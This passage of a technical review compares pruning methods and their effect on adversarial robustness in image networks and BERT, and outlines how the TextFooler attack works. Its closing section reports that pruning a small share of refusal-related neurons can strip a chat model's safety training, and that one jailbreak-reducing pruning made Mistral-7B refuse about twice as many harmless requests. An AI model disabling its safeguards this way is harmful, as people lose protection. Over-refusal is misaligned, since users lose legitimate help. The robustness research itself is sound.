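At 99% sparsity on VGG-16, TwinRep's mask, chosen by weight magnitude, beat a mask learned under attack by 4.9 points. The gain can't all be attributed to magnitude ranking, because TwinRep also had twice as many trainable parameters before pruning and did not have to prune every layer equally. In Piras and colleagues' re-test, which left out the extra images, the advantage in this setting was smaller, at 38.49% against 35.56% for HYDRA, and TwinRep was behind HYDRA in the other five CIFAR-10 settings. When the methods had to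 remove whole filters, TwinRep had the highest robust accuracy in all six CIFAR-10 settings. At 90% sparsity on ResNet18, for example, it kept 44.30%, against 41.59% for HARP.

Robust-ADMM's results don't fully fit the explanation based on layer-wise sparsity. The method ranks weights by magnitude and prunes every layer equally, yet on ResNet18 it scored 43.68% at 90% sparsity and 42.56% at 95%, slightly above HYDRA. Pushing the weights toward a sparse solution before pruning can evidently make up for pruning every layer equally, at least at these sparsities. At 99%, HYDRA was 1.6 points ahead.

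### Different starting networks

The benchmark uses the same attack, datasets and architectures for every method, but Piras and colleagues ran each method's own code with its own training recipe. Methods that prune after training started from different dense networks, and the differences between those networks are as large as many of the gaps between methods. The table shows the dense network's accuracy under AutoAttack and how much each pruned version gained or lost.

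| Method | Network | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | ResNet18 | 44.42 | −0.74 | −1.86 | −7.21 |
| HYDRA | ResNet18 | 46.92 | −3.58 | −4.47 | −8.12 |
| HARP | ResNet18 | 49.48 | −4.08 | −3.79 | −3.98 |
| Robust-ADMM | VGG16 | 41.59 | −1.67 | −3.15 | −10.29 |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 42.78 | +1.03 | −0.17 | −7.22 |
| HARP | VGG16 | 45.09 | −2.26 | −3.88 | −3.07 |

HARP leads HYDRA by 2.06 points on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, but it led by 2.56 points before pruning. On VGG16, HARP lost more points to pruning than HYDRA at both 90% and 95% sparsity. Only at 99% does HARP look clearly better on both networks, losing three to four points while the other methods lose seven or more. Using the same sparsity in every layer should hurt most at 99%, since it leaves the first layer of VGG16 with about 17 weights.

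Subtracting the dense accuracy is an imperfect correction. A weak dense network has less accuracy to lose, which favors Robust-ADMM. The correction can't be applied to Flying Bird, which has no dense network, or to the plain magnitude runs by Piras and colleagues, who list none for them. Some of plain magnitude pruning's deficit could therefore also come from the network it started from.

PwoA did start from the same dense networks as HARP. It shrinks the weights in the same way as Robust-ADMM, removes the same fraction from every layer, smallest first, and then trains the sparse network to imitate the dense one. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, its robust accuracy was 45.35%, close to HARP's 45.40%. At 99% sparsity, it was 28.95%, against 45.50% for HARP. The starting network can't explain this gap of more than 16 points, but the fine-tuning could, because PwoA never trains the sparse network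 on adversarial examples.

The ranking also changes with the dataset. On SVHN, with ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, HARP fell to 34.42% and HYDRA to 34.20%, while Robust Bird kept 42.62% and TwinRep 43.44%. Flying Bird was the best method on VGG16 at the same sparsity, with 48.80%. Piras and colleagues had to adapt several methods to SVHN and had trouble training some of them, so they drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10. Still, two size-based methods beat both learned masks by more than eight points on ResNet18, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that pruning by weight size fails under attack.

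### HARP and HYDRA in one pipeline

The 2025 S2AP study by Piras and colleagues avoids the problem of different recipes for HARP and HYDRA by training, pruning and fine-tuning both with the same adversarial loss and number of epochs. It also reports the spread across runs. The table gives the accuracy of the original versions of both methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with HARP first.

| Network | 90% | 95% | 99% |
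|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 49.47 / 46.76 | 48.29 / 42.95 | 42.24 / 36.10 |
| VGG16 | 45.53 / 43.07 | 44.74 / 40.75 | 41.38 / 33.24 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 50.52 / 50.17 | 50.57 / 49.22 | 44.68 / 42.28 |

HARP is ahead in all nine comparisons, and its lead grows with sparsity on every network. Standard deviations reach 1.4 points, so the small differences on WideResNet-28-4 could be noise, but the leads of five to eight points on the other two networks are too large to be. The main difference between the methods is that HARP also learns the sparsity of each layer. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore good evidence that how sparsity is divided among layers matters, independently of the starting network.

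On SVHN, HYDRA was ahead of HARP at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity on both ResNet18 and WideResNet-28-4, but behind it on VGG16. Some of the SVHN results are erratic. HYDRA's WideResNet had 36.29% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, 43.99% at 95% and 31.24% at 99%, which suggests that training was unstable.

The study also shows how much results depend on the pipeline. Under the same attack and limit, HARP on ResNet18 reached 45.40% at 90% sparsity in the benchmark and 49.47% in this study. At 99% sparsity, it reached 45.50% in the benchmark and 42.24% in this study. HARP thus lost nothing between 90% and 99% sparsity in the benchmark, but dropped seven points in the study's newer pipeline. A gap of three or four points between two methods from different pipelines is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their masks.

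The two studies agree more closely on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, HARP beat HYDRA at every sparsity tested, by 2.0 to 3.2 points in the benchmark and by 1.5 to 4.7 points in the S2AP experiments. Neither study tested LAMP or any other magnitude-based pruning method on ImageNet. The case against magnitude pruning there still rests on the 2020 comparison, which used magnitude masks with equal sparsity in every layer.

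Piras and colleagues also applied HYDRA to a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines information across all of them. They believe this was the first such experiment. They pruned every linear layer except the last, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.45% at 20% sparsity, 25.27% at 40% and 24.71% at 50%. They left out HARP because its method for learning each layer's sparsity would have to be redesigned for transformers, and they didn't report a magnitude-pruned control. The sparsities they tested are also far below the range where the choice of mask mattered on convolutional networks.

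### Learned masks on normally trained networks

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) makes a different claim, that sparsity alone can make an ordinary network more robust. They trained a ResNet-50 normally on pictures in several styles, froze the weights, and learned a probability of keeping each one. The search favours weights whose gradients have the same sign on every style in the training data, on the theory that these weights capture something about the objects and not the style. The search does not use adversarial examples.

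The table shows the results of attacking the dense network and its 80% sparse subnetwork with PGD on PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object in four styles. It includes results for styles the network had seen in training and for one it had not.

| Limit | Steps | Dense, seen | Sparse, seen | Dense, unseen | Sparse, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 95.98 | 96.19 | 84.37 | 85.20 |
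| 0.5/255 | 5 | 81.04 | 91.37 | 61.67 | 75.87 |
| 2/255 | 10 | 35.52 | 69.32 | 24.38 | 46.24 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 5.66 | 12.41 | 4.44 | 4.06 |

The successful attacks in the last row prove that the sparse network is not robust at the usual limit of 8/255, where both networks do worse than the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. The 69.32% in the third row is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it comes from ten steps of one attack. A mask can weaken PGD by changing the scale of the network's output scores. Without AutoAttack to check for this, part of the 33.8-point gain at 2/255 might come from a weakened attack rather than real robustness.

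The experiment also can't show whether learning the mask was necessary, because no magnitude-pruned network was attacked. Magnitude pruning was tested only for clean accuracy on unseen styles, where it fell to 46.92% at 80% sparsity while the learned mask kept 86.00%. That comparison heavily favours the learned mask, which was trained for 100,000 steps, while the magnitude-pruned network had no fine-tuning. At 60% sparsity, where pruning without fine-tuning does less damage, magnitude pruning reached 82.31% and the learned mask 87.20%. The experiment also lacks an adversarially trained dense network, the natural baseline for a claim about robustness.

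### Size against gradients in a vision transformer

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether weight size identifies the weights that matter under attack, although it doesn't remove any weights. Wang, Ding and Wang took ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights pretrained normally on ImageNet, and made it robust on CIFAR-10 by adversarially training only 5% of its weights. Their mask marks the weights that may change, and the rest keep their pretrained values.

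They compared four ways of choosing the 5% of weights, using the same training schedule and seed for each. Their own rule runs one epoch of adversarial training and picks the weights with the largest average gradient under attack.

| How the 5% were chosen | Clean | 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
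| Largest gradients under attack | 82.55 | 44.41 |
| All weights trained | 85.04 | 43.60 |

Selecting weights by size gave half the robust accuracy of selecting them by their gradients under attack. The two selections had 5.27% of their weights in common, about what two random selections of 5% would share. Selecting by clean gradients gave a 31% overlap with the selection by gradients under attack, but training those weights was hardly more effective than training the largest ones.

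This is strong evidence that the size of a weight in a normally trained transformer carries almost no information about where an attack will have the most effect. It is weaker evidence about pruning, because the network had not been trained against attacks, while magnitude pruning in this field usually ranks weights after adversarial training. A large weight may also be essential even if training leaves it unchanged. When Wang and colleagues set the largest 5% of weights in the finished network to zero, accuracy under PGD fell by 58% of its value, against 10% for a random 5%. It fell by 86% for the weights their own rule had chosen, though this test favours the rule, since only those weights had been trained to resist the attack.

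The set of important weights also changes during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the selection after one epoch, it agreed with the original for 96% of the weights. Agreement fell to 56% by the tenth epoch and stayed near that level. Their fixed mask still worked well, reaching 41.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.16% when every weight was trained. For pruning, this change is a reason to let removed weights return, as Flying Bird does, because a weight that seems unimportant under attack in the first epoch may matter by the tenth.

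## Results on language models

Most experiments on language models have used BERT, a network of about 110 million weights that Google trained to fill in words missing from text. To use BERT for a task such as sorting film reviews, engineers fine-tune it for a few epochs on labelled examples. A winning ticket in BERT starts from the pretrained weights, so rewinding means resetting the remaining weights to their pretrained values.

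Most of the image methods fine-tuned their subnetworks adversarially, which can compensate for a poor mask. The main experiment on BERT used the ordinary loss for fine-tuning, so the attack could affect the result only through the choice of which weights to keep.

### Attacks that replace words

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, the way they can shift a pixel by eight levels out of 255, so attacks on text swap or misspell words instead. The altered text should still mean the same to a reader. TextFooler, which produced most of the figures below, attacks one text at a time.

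1. Delete each word in turn, query the model, and rank the words by how much each deletion lowers its confidence in the correct label.
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect synonyms that fit the grammar and keep the meaning close to the original.
3. Try them. If one changes the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, keep the synonym that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

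The attack might replace "gripping" with "absorbing" in a film review. BERT-Attack gets its replacements from BERT, and TextBugger also misspells words. All three attacks need only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly after the attack. A fine-tuned BERT with 94.1% clean accuracy and 12.2% under TextFooler has lost 87% of its correct answers. As with images, the figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a word-by-word search can miss combinations that would work. The attack can also be too harsh, since some synonyms change the meaning of the text. Many of the results below come from only 500 reviews, which gives a standard error of about two points when the accuracy is near 50%.

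### Pruning BERT without an attack in the loop

People often cite two 2021 studies as evidence that pruned versions of BERT are less robust than the original, but neither study tested IMP tickets under a word-substitution attack.

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) removed 45% of BERT's attention heads, the units that relate the words of a text to each other. They used the MNLI task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

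| Version of BERT | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 8.1 |
| 45% of heads removed | 80.9 | 9.1 |
| Then fine-tuned again | 83.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the original instead | 84.2 | 8.3 |

Pruning itself slightly raised accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell only after further fine-tuning, which Xu and colleagues attribute to renewed overfitting. All four figures are so low that a one-point difference means little. Xu and colleagues also rounded the original model's weights to eight bits, which raised accuracy under attack to 40.2%, and further fine-tuning then lowered it to 7.1%. TextFooler scores can therefore change fivefold without adversarial training.

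In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) pruned networks by weight size, gradually during fine-tuning and without rewinding. They tested the networks on examples designed to defeat shortcuts. In MNLI, two sentences that share many words usually get the label "follows", so a model can score well by checking for shared words. The HANS test set includes pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

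At 60% sparsity, accuracy on MNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.4%, but accuracy on HANS fell from 59.8% to 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other two tasks had smaller losses of one to three points. Du and colleagues also split the MNLI examples into easy ones, which a model can solve with a shortcut, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 points at 85%. They conclude that pruned models overfit the shortcuts. But the gap would also widen if hard examples simply needed more weights, so this result doesn't establish the cause.

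Like corrupted images, the HANS sentences are the same for every network, so scores on them don't measure resistance to an attacker. The finding has also not held up everywhere. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) reports the opposite for networks trained on many languages, although pruning the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) made a crucial difference.

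Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, pruned BERT on the same three tasks as Du and colleagues and saw small improvements on HANS and on PAWS, a similar test for pairs of questions. They trained their subnetworks for longer, which may explain why their results differ from those of Du and colleagues, who note that more epochs can help on such tests.

Liu and colleagues also varied the ranking rule and the loss separately. They compared IMP with masks learned through the straight-through estimator, each with the ordinary loss and with one designed to discourage shortcuts. For the second loss, they first train a simple model that sees only the shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share. They then combine its probabilities $p_b$ with BERT's probabilities $p_m$:

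$$L = -\log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_m + \log p_b)\big]_y .$$

If BERT gives each of two classes 50%, the loss is 0.11 when the shortcut model gives the correct class 90% and 2.30 when it gives the correct class 10%. Examples that the shortcut already solves therefore hardly affect training.

Using this loss for pruning improved the results on the shortcut tests for both ranking rules. Learned masks generally did better than IMP, but not always at 90% sparsity. Liu and colleagues included examples without the shortcut in the search and found subnetworks of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT that reached nearly 100% accuracy on HANS, at 20% to 70% sparsity and without changing any weights. Pruning can thus remove a shortcut or strengthen it, and the loss used to find the mask strongly affects which happens.

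### Learning the mask under attack

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the closest language-model counterpart to HYDRA.

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task with the ordinary loss, then freeze its weights.
2. Attach a hard concrete gate to each weight and train the gates for 20 epochs on an adversarial loss plus a penalty on open gates.
3. Rank the weights by their gates' trained numbers and remove the lowest in a single cut.
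4. Return the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them for three epochs with the ordinary loss.

One search gives a subnetwork of any sparsity, because only the cut in step 3 changes. Step 2 runs a form of PGD on the word embeddings rather than swapping words, taking steps of fixed length in the direction of the gradient. Zheng and colleagues set no explicit limit on the change, but on one dataset the change starts at a size of 0.05 and is followed by five steps of 0.03, so it can't exceed about 0.2. To save computation, they use a variant called FreeLB, which also collects the gradients for the gates during these steps. Since the search attack differs from the test attacks, a good score under TextFooler can't come from training on TextFooler's own substitutions.

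Zheng and colleagues ran ablations that removed one part of the method at a time. Together with the main results, these form a two-by-two comparison of the ranking rule and the loss. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the TextFooler attack. IMDB contains film reviews, SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic.

| Loss behind the mask | Ranking rule | IMDB, 20% sparsity | AG News, 40% | SST-2, 30% |
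|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned BERT | none | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Clean | IMP | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| Clean | Learned mask | 93.4 / 5.4 | 94.5 / 8.8 | 91.2 / 3.5 |
| Adversarial | IMP | 94.0 / 15.1 | 94.2 / 16.1 | 92.2 / 6.2 |
| Adversarial | Learned mask | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

Learning the mask helped only when combined with the adversarial loss. With the clean loss, the learned mask was slightly worse under attack than IMP on all three datasets. With the adversarial loss, it was better by 40.5 points on IMDB, 12.4 on AG News and 20.5 on SST-2. The adversarial loss also helped IMP, but only by 2 to 8 points.

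These differences barely show in clean accuracy. On IMDB, the four subnetworks' accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on clean reviews but by as much as 50 points under attack.

Layer-wise sparsity can't explain the result either. Zheng and colleagues tested random masks with the same share of weights in each layer as the learned ones, and these reached 7.4% under TextFooler on IMDB, 6.3% on AG News and 2.4% on SST-2. The robust tickets also beat full BERT models trained with FreeLB, which reached 27.2%, 24.3% and 14.4% on the same datasets. The size of the gain depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack, the AG News ticket reached only 12.1%, about one point above the best full-size defence.

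Zheng and colleagues describe the IMP variant only as the same method with IMP instead of mask learning, which leaves unclear how the adversarial loss entered it. The instructions published with their code list one script each for fine-tuning, the adversarial search, and the final retraining, but none for IMP. The most natural reading is that in each round they trained BERT on the adversarial loss and removed the smallest weights, and that they ended with ordinary fine-tuning.

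If so, the attack could influence the mask only by changing the sizes of the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves BERT's pretrained weights only a little, so their order by size probably still reflects pretraining much more than the attack. This would explain why the adversarial loss helped IMP so little. It would also limit how far the comparison applies to image networks, where adversarial training usually starts from random weights and has a hundred or more epochs to change their sizes.

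### How well the result holds up

Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90%, picked the one at which the learned mask was most robust, and used it for IMP too. This inflates the learned mask's score, though probably by a few points at most, and IMP might have done better at another sparsity. They plotted the robustness of tickets from IMP with the clean loss at every sparsity, and these stayed less robust than the learned tickets until both were very sparse. They don't report the same curve for IMP with the adversarial loss, so the gap between that method and the learned mask could be smaller than the table suggests.

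At very high sparsity, the learned tickets were no more robust than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning grew with sparsity and was largest at 99%. BERT's tickets do best while they still have most of their weights, which suggests that the search mainly removes a minority of harmful weights. Zheng and colleagues also interpret it this way, arguing that some pretrained weights contribute nothing to accuracy and reduce robustness, much as weight A does in the three-weight classifier.

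Giving the kept weights new random values, to test the mask separately from the weights, reduced accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 0.2% on IMDB, 0.4% on AG News and 2.1% on SST-2. The mask is therefore not robust by itself, but this control discards everything BERT learned in pretraining, and it also lowered clean accuracy to 83.1% on SST-2.

The opposite test is more informative. Zheng and colleagues kept the ticket's weights at their pretrained values, randomized all the others, and fine-tuned the full network. This network preserves the ticket's choice of pretrained weights but not its structure, because no weights are removed.

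| Network | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ticket | 55.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 |
| Full network with the ticket's pretrained weights, 3 epochs | 13.4 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| The same, 10 epochs | 18.6 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| Unpruned BERT, 3 epochs | 12.2 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

On SST-2, the full network slightly outperformed the ticket after ten epochs, so replacing the connections' pretrained values worked as well as removing the connections. On IMDB, most of the gain depended on removing them.

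The last two rows also differ in training time, which matters. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORTicket*, fine-tuned unpruned BERT for 10 epochs instead of 3. The table compares unpruned BERT, listed first, with Zheng and colleagues' tickets under TextFooler.

| Study | Epochs for BERT | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
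|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 12.2 / 55.6 | 14.9 / 28.5 | 5.0 / 26.7 |
| Xi and colleagues | 10 | 11.8 / 58.6 | 28.6 / 35.2 | 17.9 / 28.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 28.4 / 58.6 | 28.6 / 35.2 | 8.0 / 21.0 |

With longer training, ordinary BERT does as well on AG News as the ticket did in the original paper, and the ticket's lead there shrinks from 13.6 points to 6.6. On SST-2 the lead falls from 21.7 points to between 10 and 13. It stays at 30 points or more only on IMDB. The unpruned baseline is also unstable, since two studies that both trained it for 10 epochs report 11.8% and 28.4% on IMDB.

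This affects the two-by-two comparison less than the comparison with unpruned BERT, because all four subnetworks should have had the same short final fine-tuning. Longer training might still narrow the gaps between them. The three papers share several authors from the same group at Fudan University, and many figures in the last two rows are identical, so the later studies are not independent replications.

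### Robust early-bird tickets

Zheng and colleagues' search takes 20 epochs. In Xi and colleagues' measurements, finding and training one of these tickets takes about two and a half times as long as adversarially training the full BERT with PGD. Xi and colleagues shortened the search by looking for the ticket early in training, as Robust Bird does on images.

The EarlyRobust method removes whole attention heads and neurons. Each head and neuron gets a trainable coefficient that multiplies its output. BERT and the coefficients train together on the adversarial loss, with a penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero. As in Robust Bird, the search stops once the mask settles, which usually takes only 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. EarlyRobust then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tunes with the ordinary loss.

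Training took between a fourteenth and a seventh as long as PGD training. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for the full method and two controls.

| Subnetwork | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyRobust | 63.8 | 41.0 | 28.8 |
| Same search with the clean loss | 6.4 | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| Randomly chosen heads and neurons | 6.2 | 19.4 | 9.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the adversarial loss, as it did for the learned masks. The early search did at least as well as the 20-epoch search on every dataset. The experiment has no IMP baseline, so it adds no evidence about weight size, but it shows that the attack can influence the mask without a separate search over frozen weights, provided that a trainable quantity measures each unit's importance.

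On IMDB, robustness depended heavily on how pruning was distributed across layers. When Xi and colleagues removed the same share of heads and neurons from every layer, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 1.2%. Ranking only the heads across the whole network raised it to 35.4%, ranking only the neurons that way raised it to 56.0%, and doing both raised it to 63.8%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.7% in all four cases. On AG News the same change added only about four points, so the effect may not be as large on other tasks as on IMDB.

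### The attack in the search or in the final training

Zhou and colleagues ran the search only once, on BERT's original task of predicting hidden words, and reused the resulting ranking of heads and neurons for five different tasks. They also varied where they applied the adversarial loss. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler attacks. Its last column is QQP, a task in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

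| Loss in the search | Loss in the final fine-tuning | IMDB | AG News | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 25.3 | 21.2 | 27.2 |
| Clean | Adversarial | 35.7 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 61.6 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 73.4 | 45.4 | 38.6 |

For BERT, using the attack only in the mask search gave better results than using it only in the final fine-tuning, by 25.9 points on IMDB and 10.0 on AG News. The 1.9-point difference on QQP is too small to support a conclusion. Using the attack in both stages gave the best results on every task. The search ran on a general collection of text, so the harmful units seem to be partly the same across tasks.

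### Chat models

The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer the model would normally refuse. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that several groups have found that removing 1% to 5% of a chat model's neurons, chosen for their role in refusals, can greatly weaken its safety training while barely affecting its general abilities. Pruning can also make jailbreaks less successful. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B, selecting those whose inputs were more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Several kinds of jailbreak then succeeded much less often, but the model also refused about twice as many harmless requests. Both results concern small cuts aimed at particular behaviour, not general compression. A comparison of IMP with learned masks on a chat model, at equal sparsity and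 under the same adversarial prompts, is still missing.
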